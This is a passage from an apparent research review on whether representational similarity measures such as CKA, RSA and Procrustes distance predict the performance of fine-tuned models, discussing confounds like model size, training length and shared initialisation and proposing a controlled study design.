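On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. The researchers suggest that varied photographs offer many useful cues, such as the background, so models can succeed in different ways. Telling closely related flowers apart may require a particular set of features, so the models that succeed have similar representations. This explanation is plausible, but the strength of the correlation also depends on how widely accuracy varies on each dataset.

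A shared backbone might strengthen the relationship between similarity and performance, because it removes some of the reasons for two accurate models to differ. In this study, the training objective strongly affected how similar models were to one another, and models fine-tuned from one backbone share a pretraining objective. But a shared backbone also narrows the range of accuracies. The ReSi benchmark suggests that the relationship would still depend on the dataset, since CKA closely tracked the larger image model's accuracy gaps on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet-100, though both datasets cover many domains.

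The study also found that pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.76 across pairs of datasets. The agreement was weaker for medical images and for photographs of aircraft. Measuring similarity on whatever images are available may therefore give a different ranking than measuring it on the target images.

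### Which measures track behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, measured agreement between models instead of accuracy gaps. They fitted new linear classifiers to the representations of 19 image models on 20 datasets. For each pair of models, they compared the classifiers' outputs in nine ways, including how often both were right on the same images and whether they confused the same classes. They checked how well eight representational similarity measures tracked the average of these comparisons.

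Procrustes distance had the highest average correlation (0.70), followed by CKA (0.66) and RSA (0.53). Linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression on one model's activations predicts the other's, had a correlation of 0.30, and CCA had one of 0.22.

These figures support the agreement version of claim A, but untrained networks may account for much of the correlation. Bo and colleagues included versions of four architectures with random weights. If these were four of the 19 models, 60 of the 171 pairs combined a trained network with an untrained one, and the two networks in such a pair will have different representations and give very different answers. Procrustes distance clearly separated trained from untrained networks, while CCA and linear predictivity barely did. A measure could therefore score well in this test just by separating trained networks from untrained ones.

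This may explain why the ranking of measures is almost the opposite of the one in Ding and colleagues' HANS experiment, which included only trained models. The experiments also differ in that the HANS experiment tested language models on unfamiliar inputs with their original heads. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore finer variations, such as differences in initialisation, so their results are a poor guide to choosing a measure for fine-tuning runs that differ only in seed.

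### Language models that are most alike where they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that, for most kinds of problem, language models were more alike on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most of them solved. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models converged because they represent the world correctly. They gave 800 problems from four benchmarks to 14 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and compared the models' activations at the last token of each problem. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten models solved. The pattern held when they added two models with about 70 billion parameters, with averages of 0.901 and 0.839.

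The difference varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.110 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.084 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.007 |
| GSM8K (maths) | −0.122 |

The reversal is clear for two benchmarks, negligible for one, and absent for maths, where the models were more alike on problems they solved. Usama and Chang suggest that a maths problem has only a few correct solution methods, so successful models have to work similarly. The explanation for the flower images was much the same, and both explanations were proposed after the results were known. If these explanations are right, similarity should track performance best on tasks with few workable methods.

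The CKA values mean little on their own because Usama and Chang used CKA without debiasing. Murphy and colleagues' approximation gives a score of about 0.91 for two unrelated random tables with 201 inputs and 2,000 columns. Scores for real layers should be inflated less, and by about the same amount in the hard and easy groups, because the groups are similar in size. A neighbour measure also gave the same ordering (0.645 against 0.584), so the difference between the groups is more credible than either CKA value.

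Inflation is a greater problem for another of their findings, that average CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). Smaller groups of problems have more inflated scores, and the number of problems in each group varied between pairs of models, so inflation may account for some or all of the difference.

Usama and Chang also found that training made the models less alike. Average CKA fell from 0.864 between the untrained models to 0.612 between the trained ones, and the neighbour measure fell too. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their common design. Shared starting weights could likewise explain much of the similarity between models fine-tuned from one backbone.

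Their layer-by-layer results fit those of Dwivedi and Roig. Average CKA was 0.875 before the layer where a probe could first predict whether a model's answer would be correct, and 0.274 after it. The difference between hard and easy problems was absent in the early layers and largest near the end. High similarity in early layers thus mostly shows that the models encode the problem in similar ways.

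This study compares groups of problems rather than better and worse models, so it doesn't directly test claims A, B or C. It does show that high similarity on a set of inputs isn't evidence that the models handle those inputs well. The same caution applies to models that share a backbone. Most of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models failed on subject-object swaps, and the models that failed could have very similar representations of those sentences because they make the same mistake.

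### Similar layers and different answers

Image classifiers can fail when someone makes tiny, deliberate changes to an image, but training on such altered images can make a classifier more robust. Earlier research had proposed that robust classifiers learn nearly the same representation regardless of architecture. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested whether these classifiers also make the same predictions.

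On ImageNet, classifiers with the same level of robustness had more similar representations at the layer just before the head when that level was higher, according to CKA, Procrustes distance, neighbour overlap and a fourth measure based on topology. But the more robust classifiers agreed less in their answers on ordinary images. For the most robust classifiers, CKA, Procrustes distance and the topological measure gave higher similarity on images where two models disagreed than on images where they agreed. Neighbour overlap was slightly lower on the images where they disagreed, by less than one neighbour in ten.

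Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary images, so they can disagree more often. To test whether the heads also contributed to the disagreement, Klabunde and colleagues removed the heads of the most robust classifiers and trained new linear ones, all with the same procedure. The new heads were less accurate than the original ones, which would normally mean less agreement. Yet they agreed with each other more than the original heads of either the robust or the standard classifiers did, except in pairs that included one small, weak network. So the similar layers could support similar answers, but the original heads had used them differently.

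This is direct evidence against the agreement version of claim A for models that keep their own heads. The link between robustness and similar representations found on ImageNet only partly held on other datasets. On ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, only neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness.

Fine-tuned models are open to the same problem, because each run usually trains its own new head. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment on the 100 BERT models by freezing each model's layers, training new heads on MNLI with one procedure and one seed, and testing them on HANS. If the spread in HANS accuracy shrank a lot, much of the difference between the models would be in their heads, which comparisons of layers can't detect. If the spread stayed the same, the difference would be in the layers, as Ding and colleagues' correlations suggest.

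### Comparing what fine-tuning adds

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked whether more capable language models also adapt in more similar ways. They compared the changes that give a model a new behaviour, rather than how models represent inputs. They froze 14 language models and trained a "shift adapter" on each one for each of 75 behaviours, such as answering in French or adopting a persona. A shift adapter is one learned vector per layer, which the model adds to its activations for every input.

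Each model thus had 75 learned shifts, and Gröger and colleagues measured whether two models arranged them similarly, for example by placing the shifts for French and Spanish close together. They defined a pair's capability as the weaker model's ability to predict Wikipedia text. Across the 91 pairs, capability had a rank correlation of 0.68 with similarity measured by RSA (p = 0.003), 0.40 by neighbour overlap (p = 0.033) and −0.38 by CKA. There is no sign that more capable models are more alike by CKA, though the negative correlation is not strong evidence that they are less alike.

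Whether the 14 models and 75 behaviours support convergence therefore depends on the measure. One possible reason is that RSA compares only the ranking of the angles between shifts, while CKA also depends on their lengths, so a few long shifts could dominate CKA. The p-values are more trustworthy than those in many similarity studies, because the researchers calculated them by shuffling the models' labels instead of treating the 91 pairs as independent. Like Huh and colleagues' grouping by capability, the result concerns whether strong models resemble one another. It doesn't show that similarity could identify the better of two models fine-tuned from one backbone.

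Another part of the study applies directly to models with a shared backbone. Gröger and colleagues fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 tasks and measured how the activations at the last input token changed. They split the change into a part that was constant across inputs and a part that varied. The constant part made up 81% of the change after full fine-tuning and 83% after LoRA, measured by squared size. Keeping only the constant part of LoRA's update preserved 85% of its performance gain. Shift adapters, which add only a constant, raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA reached 74.5%.

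This is a problem for claim C, because centring removes the constant part before most measures compare the layers. If a shift adapter adds a vector at one layer, CKA between that layer's activations before and after the addition is exactly 1, however much the vector improves performance. Later layers process the shifted activations in ways that depend on the input, so their scores can still fall. LoRA kept 61% of its gain when the researchers removed the constant part, so that part does not explain the whole gain. But CKA and the centred version of Procrustes distance would ignore about four-fifths of fine-tuning's change to these activations. A study of one backbone could check whether this matters by recording how far each layer's average activation moved and testing whether that distance predicts performance better than CKA does.

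## Model size, training length and shared initialisation as confounds

A correlation between similarity and performance is useful only if it holds among the models someone is choosing between. A confound can create a correlation that disappears within that group, or hide one that exists there.

### Model size

Suppose a study measures how similar eight models are to a reference model. Four are small and four are large (the numbers are made up):

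| Small models: similarity | Small models: accuracy | Large models: similarity | Large models: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0.90 | 80% |
| 0.40 | 62% | 0.80 | 82% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 0.90 | 82% |

Within each size, the correlation between similarity and accuracy is exactly 0. Across all eight models it is about 0.97 (0.8 by rank), because the large models are both more similar to the reference and more accurate. The score separates large models from small ones, but model size is already known, and the score doesn't help to choose among models of the same size.

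Pooling models of different sizes can also hide a real relationship. Suppose two small models have similarities of 0.80 and 0.90 and accuracies of 60% and 62%, while two large models have similarities of 0.40 and 0.50 and accuracies of 80% and 82%. Within each size, the more similar model is more accurate, but the correlation across all four is −0.94.

The simplest control is to compute the correlation separately for each model size. Researchers can also shuffle the accuracies among models of the same size and check how often the shuffled data give a correlation as high as the real one. In the eight-model example, every shuffle gives a correlation between 0.94 and 0.99, so the observed 0.97 is no evidence that similarity predicts accuracy among models of the same size.

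Model size can also raise the similarity score, even between unrelated models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to width and depth. CKA's chance level rises with width, the number of units in a layer. By Murphy and colleagues' approximation, two unrelated representations of 1,024 inputs would score about 0.16 if each had 192 units and 0.89 if each had 8,192. Neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem, since its chance level with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs is about 0.01 at any width.

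Depth matters when researchers don't know which layers to compare and so report the highest score across all pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the rows of one model's tables, using the same shuffle at every layer, and repeating the whole search for the highest score. After many shuffles, they take the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ and rescale the real score s:

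calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.86 if the threshold is 0.30, but only 0.33 if it is 0.85.

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models, following Huh and colleagues' method. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's rank in capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
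| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, they increasingly share the same neighbours for each input, but their overall geometry does not become more similar. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that neighbour overlap differs from CKA both in using only nearby inputs and in ignoring exact distances. They therefore built a measure that ignores exact distances but covers all the inputs. For each model, they find the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network (a minimum spanning tree), then count the links that two models share. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration. The trend weakened when they required the linked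 inputs to be about equally far apart in both models.

So models seem to fail to converge specifically on exact distances. However, the new measure is still largely local, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The strictest distance requirement is also extreme, since a 0.1% difference in distance removes nearly all of a link's weight, so the weakening at moderate settings is better evidence.

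Neither study shows that similarity predicts performance among models of the same size. Calibration removes the similarity that width and depth produce by chance, but larger models are still more capable and may have genuinely more similar representations. Size could therefore explain the correlations that remain after calibration.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* separates size from other factors by regressing the similarity of all 435 pairs of 30 representations, drawn from text, image and language models, on properties such as parameter count, depth, width, training data and release year. Similarity increased with the amount of training data for the less-trained member of the pair and with the release year of the older one. Pairs of text representations were much more alike than pairs of text and image representations.

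These results suggest that training data and modality also need controls. But the properties are correlated, since newer models tend to have more training data, and ridge regression spreads weight across correlated properties, so it can't identify which one is responsible. The regression also predicts only similarity, so it can't show how much of a link between similarity and performance these factors explain.

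Models fine-tuned from one backbone have the same width and depth, so size can't distort comparisons among them. Size becomes a confound when a study pools several backbones, as Yu and colleagues did.

### Training length

Longer fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on the new task, at least at first, and moves the model further from its backbone. In a study that mixes short and long runs, the models furthest from the backbone may therefore do best, even if distance itself has no effect on accuracy. Suppose the number of training steps correlates at −0.8 with similarity to the backbone and at 0.7 with accuracy, and nothing else connects similarity with accuracy. If the relationships are linear, similarity and accuracy will correlate at −0.8 × 0.7 = −0.56.

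Partial correlation removes this component:

r(S, P given T) = (r(S, P) − r(S, T) × r(P, T)) / √((1 − r(S, T)²)(1 − r(P, T)²))

Here S is similarity, P is performance and T is training length. If the observed correlation were −0.70 instead of −0.56, about −0.33 would remain. The formula works poorly when accuracy rises and then falls, so it is safer to compare models only at the same number of steps.

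Training can change a model's weights a lot without changing its outputs much. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, followed the Pythia language models late in pretraining. The squared distance the weights moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, while the squared distance between outputs grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps would therefore multiply the squared distance by about 10 for the weights but only 1.6 for the outputs. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the outputs changed faster, and their squared distance would grow by a factor of about 2.1.

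A similarity score that tracks changes in the weights would therefore keep falling after the model's behaviour had nearly stopped changing. Kishino and colleagues did not measure similarity between layers, and CKA may be insensitive to much of this weight drift, so the size of the effect on CKA is unknown.

Conversely, accuracy can improve while representations barely change. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small Transformers from scratch to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models were given code numbers for the cities but not their coordinates. Their internal representations of the cities were essentially fixed after the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising. Similarity to the final representation would therefore be almost constant across later checkpoints, so it couldn't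 be used to tell which was more accurate. This setting was small and synthetic, and fine-tuning may differ because the backbone starts with a useful representation.

If training improves a model by changing its representations, controlling for training length hides part of a real effect. The control still makes sense for prediction, because anyone with the training log already knows how long a run lasted, and similarity is useful only if it improves on predictions made from that length.

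### Shared initialisation

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared image networks fine-tuned from one ImageNet backbone with networks of the same design trained from random weights. The table gives CKA at successive depths for networks trained on chest X-rays.

| Pair | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
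| Two fine-tuned networks | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned network and backbone | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned network and one trained from random weights | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two networks trained from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned networks were far more alike than those trained from random weights, although Neyshabur and colleagues describe both kinds as accurate. A high similarity score may therefore reflect shared initialisation more than similar performance. But the near-zero values are surprisingly low. On other medical images, Zu and colleagues found last-layer CKA of 0.36 and 0.67 between a pretrained backbone and networks trained from random weights, so the size of the contrast may depend on how the researchers computed CKA.

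The fine-tuned networks also had more mistakes in common than networks trained from random weights. When Neyshabur and colleagues gradually blended the weights of one fine-tuned network into those of another, performance did not drop along the way. They describe such networks as lying in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. When the networks had been trained from random weights, performance did drop, even if both had started from the same random weights.

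Starting from pretrained weights can also improve performance without the network reusing any visual features. Networks with pretrained weights still learned faster when the researchers shuffled every pixel in the images, which makes the backbone's visual features useless. In a study that mixes fine-tuned networks with ones trained from random weights, the starting point could therefore create a correlation between similarity and performance by raising both.

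If all the models share a backbone, the starting point is constant and can't create a correlation between similarity and performance. But sharing a backbone doesn't make the models equivalent. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI and found two loss basins. They took the five best and five worst models on the HANS word-overlap category and interpolated between the weights of pairs of models. The MNLI loss usually rose along the path between a good model and a bad one, but usually not between two good or two bad models.

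To measure this, they define the barrier between models θ₁ and θ₂ as

BH = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂))]

where L is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. Their distance between two models is the largest such barrier on any stretch of the line between them. They used it to sort the models into two groups, and group membership predicted HANS accuracy far better than the sharpness of the loss around each model. The method needs labelled MNLI examples but no HANS examples. Ordinary distance between the weights behaved similarly.

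This grouping could affect the correlations that Ding and colleagues found, which come from the same models and the same HANS category. If similarity mainly detects which group a model belongs to, it could correlate with accuracy across all 100 models but not within either group. For example, if the smaller group held 30 models and both similarity and accuracy separated the groups perfectly, the split alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.63, close to the highest values they found. The real groups are less cleanly separated. Repeating the analysis within each group would show whether similarity can rank models or only sort them into two types.

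Longer training doesn't necessarily bring the groups together. Juneja and colleagues found two similar groups among models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrased questions. With more training, some of the worse models near the boundary moved towards the better group, but models near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. Longer training could therefore strengthen a correlation that comes from the split between the groups.

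Models with shared ancestry also tend to have more similar outputs. Kishino and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between language models, which measures how differently they assign probabilities to text, in bits per byte. The median was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between randomly chosen models of the same type, and 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type. But compressing models to 8-bit precision, which adds no new skill, changed their outputs by a median of 0.44. And two small Pythia models pretrained from different seeds, with the same data and recipe but different starting weights, were only about 0.1 apart, so models can have similar outputs without shared ancestry.

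Models can have highly similar representations without shared ancestry. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models, none derived from another, on 200 questions. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. With random weights, the average fell to 0.46, so the shared Transformer design explains only part of the similarity.

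They also compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of each model at layer 18. Average debiased CKA was 0.80 between two versions of the same model and 0.65 between unrelated models, but the ranges overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). Both are Qwen models, so they may share training data even though neither was derived from the other.

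Tang and colleagues found that training makes language models more alike, but Usama and Chang found the opposite. Usama and Chang did not debias CKA, which may explain part of the disagreement, but their neighbour measure also fell with training. It is therefore unclear how much similarity to expect between unrelated language models, which makes a CKA of 0.8 between two fine-tuned models hard to interpret.

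### A narrow range of similarity

A shared backbone can also hide a real relationship by making all the models nearly equally similar. Suppose similarity and accuracy have a correlation r across a varied set of models, and a study uses a subset in which the spread of similarity is u times as wide. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation in the subset is

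r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the spread of similarity is one-fifth as wide, the correlation falls to 0.12 / √0.6544, or about 0.15. A given change in similarity still goes with the same change in accuracy, but similarity varies so little that other influences account for nearly all the variation in accuracy.

A study needs about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 350 to detect one of 0.15. A study of ten runs that differ only in seed could therefore easily miss a relationship that is strong across a wider range of fine-tuned models.

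Similarity to the backbone can vary widely. Among the MedSAM models that Haralovic and colleagues fine-tuned in different ways, CKA with the backbone on skin images ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. Varying the fine-tuning method or learning rate widens the range, but it also reintroduces confounds that a study avoids by varying only the seed. Studies should report the spread of similarity along with the correlation, so that readers can judge whether a low correlation reflects a weak relationship or a range too narrow to reveal one.

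### Shared data and shared tasks

Two models fine-tuned from one backbone may also share some fine-tuning data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of such overlap by training pairs of models from scratch on datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. CKA generally rose with the overlap, including in image classifiers and small language models, with a few exceptions among networks trained to compress and reconstruct images.

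To separate the task from the data, they made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. Both models in a pair saw the same images, but the labels they learned could differ. In one pair, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In other pairs, the labels shared one attribute or all three (colour, shape and digit). CKA rose as the labels shared more attributes, even though the images never changed.

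However, on two image datasets, models whose training sets shared fewer classes were more alike on familiar images. Li and colleagues suggest this is because models with more shared classes had more widely spread features, but CKA ignores overall scale, so a wider spread alone wouldn't lower it.

Overlap in training data could produce apparent support for claim A. Two models trained on much of the same data may be both more alike internally and closer in accuracy, and a researcher who knew the training sets could predict this without comparing any layers. In a study where models differ only in random seed, all of them share the same training data, so overlap can't explain differences between pairs. Researchers often can't measure the overlap between models downloaded from the internet.

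The relationship between tasks can have a similar effect. Park took one model trained on seven geometric tasks and fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities, using a single task each time. Performance on those cities in the other tasks improved by varying amounts, which partly tracked the CKA between separate models trained from scratch on each task. Here CKA helped predict how fine-tuned models would perform by measuring how related the tasks were, so it couldn't have ranked models fine-tuned on the same task. Much of the correlation may come from the distance task, which had unusually low CKA with the others and produced no transfer.

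### The inputs used for the comparison

Inputs that look alike as raw data tend to have similar representations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this with the first layer of an image network. CKA was 0.99 between two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, but 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. They then measured the similarity between the raw images and subtracted the part of each layer's grid that it could explain:

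K′ = K − αK₀

K is the layer's similarity grid, K₀ is the same grid for the raw images, and α is the regression coefficient. CKA fell to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair, which is the more sensible order. This demonstration used only 20 images, so small-sample inflation may account for part of the original 0.99.

The correction improved predictions of performance much less. Cui and colleagues trained 50 image networks from random weights and repeated Ding and colleagues' test on corrupted images. The average rank correlation between a network's distance from the best network and its shortfall in accuracy rose only from 0.139 to 0.145. When every network sees the same images, the structure of those images probably raises all the similarity scores by similar amounts and barely changes their ranking.

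The correction made more difference when the inputs came from different languages. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected languages less like English to move the model further from its backbone. The similarity between languages had a correlation of −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only four languages.

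*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that when inputs come from many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two networks separate those categories, which any competent classifier does. In its comparison of image models, the lowest-capacity ones were the most alike. The paper suggests that small models have little room to develop distinct representations. Using only pictures of different dog breeds revealed differences between models that the broader set of images had hidden.

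A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two models arrange ten equally common categories identically but disagree completely about how images within a category relate to one another. In each model, half of the variance is between categories, spread evenly over nine directions, and half is within them, spread evenly over 90. CKA squares the variance in each direction, so the shared and unshared parts are weighted in proportion to 1/9 and 1/90, and debiased CKA is about (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/90) = 0.91. On images from a single category, it would be close to 0.

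MNLI sentences may hide differences between the 100 BERT models in the same way. Researchers could also compare the models on sentence pairs that contain the same words in a different order. These pairs wouldn't need labels.

Similarity can also mislead when two features are correlated in the test inputs. Dujmovic et al. (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, showed that systems that classify objects in very different ways can have high RSA scores on such images. For example, if objects with similar shapes also have similar colours, a system that uses shape and one that uses colour could produce nearly the same pattern of similarities. Word overlap and entailment may be correlated in MNLI. The remedy is to build inputs in which the two features vary independently, but this requires some idea of which features are involved.

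A more general check is to repeat the comparison on several sets of inputs, as *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* does.

### Pairs of models are not independent

With ten runs per setting, as in ReSi, a single run with both unusual representations and unusual accuracy can produce a rank correlation of about 0.48 between dissimilarity and accuracy gap across the 45 pairs. If one run has unusual representations and one has unusual accuracy for unrelated reasons, they will be the same run one time in ten by chance. A test that treats the pairs as independent would nevertheless give the correlation a p-value below 0.001.

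A better test keeps the similarity scores fixed and shuffles the accuracies among the models. After each shuffle, the researcher recalculates the 45 accuracy gaps and their correlation with dissimilarity. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. In this example it would be about 0.1, as it should be. Shuffling the 45 gaps themselves would not work, because it would separate the nine gaps that involve the unusual run.

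If the models also differ in size or training length, the researcher should shuffle accuracies only among models with the same size and training length. Otherwise the result may reflect only those differences. For claim B, the researcher should also leave the reference model out of the ranking.

### A design that controls for these factors

A study could control for all of these factors with BERT-sized models and a moderate amount of compute. It could do 96 runs per backbone, covering every combination of two training sets, four learning rates and 12 seeds. As with MNLI and HANS, the runs should have similar accuracy on familiar data but differ widely on unfamiliar data. Every run should update all the weights, because a frozen encoder has a CKA of 1 with its backbone regardless of performance.

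| Factor | Control |
|---|---|
| Model size | Repeat the study at three sizes within one model family and analyse each size separately |
| Training length | Save every run at the same three step counts and compare only models at the same count |
| Shared initialisation | At each size, add a second backbone that differs only in pretraining seed |
| Data and task | Give the two training sets the same task but no examples in common, and compare only models with the same set |
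| Test inputs | Measure similarity on familiar inputs, on a broad unlabelled set and on a narrow set of near-identical inputs |
| Few inputs, many dimensions | Use several times as many inputs as the layer has units, and debias CKA |
| Choice of layer and measure | Choose both on the first backbone and apply them unchanged to the second |
| Dependent pairs | Shuffle accuracies among models with the same settings |

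At each step count, the researcher would compare the 12 runs that share a training set and learning rate, then combine the results from all eight groups. This would be enough to detect a within-group correlation of about 0.3. Checking whether the runs fall into separate basins would show whether any correlation comes from a split between two types of model.

Matching the runs more closely reduces the variation in their similarity, which could shrink a true correlation of 0.6 to a level that 96 runs can't detect. To widen the range without bringing the confounds back, the researcher could add a set of runs and randomly assign each one a different strength of penalty for moving away from the backbone, keeping the weight on the task loss and every other setting fixed. Because the assignment is random, training length, data and learning rate can't explain a relationship between the strength of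 the penalty and performance. The penalty might still affect performance other than through similarity, so these runs would test the effect of enforcing similarity, which is relevant mainly to claim C.

The last step is to test whether representational similarity improves on a predictor that takes less compute. Using runs from the first backbone, the researcher would fit one predictor of accuracy that uses only the settings in the training log and the distance the weights have moved, and another that also uses similarity. Similarity would be worth measuring if including it reduced the prediction error on runs from the second backbone.
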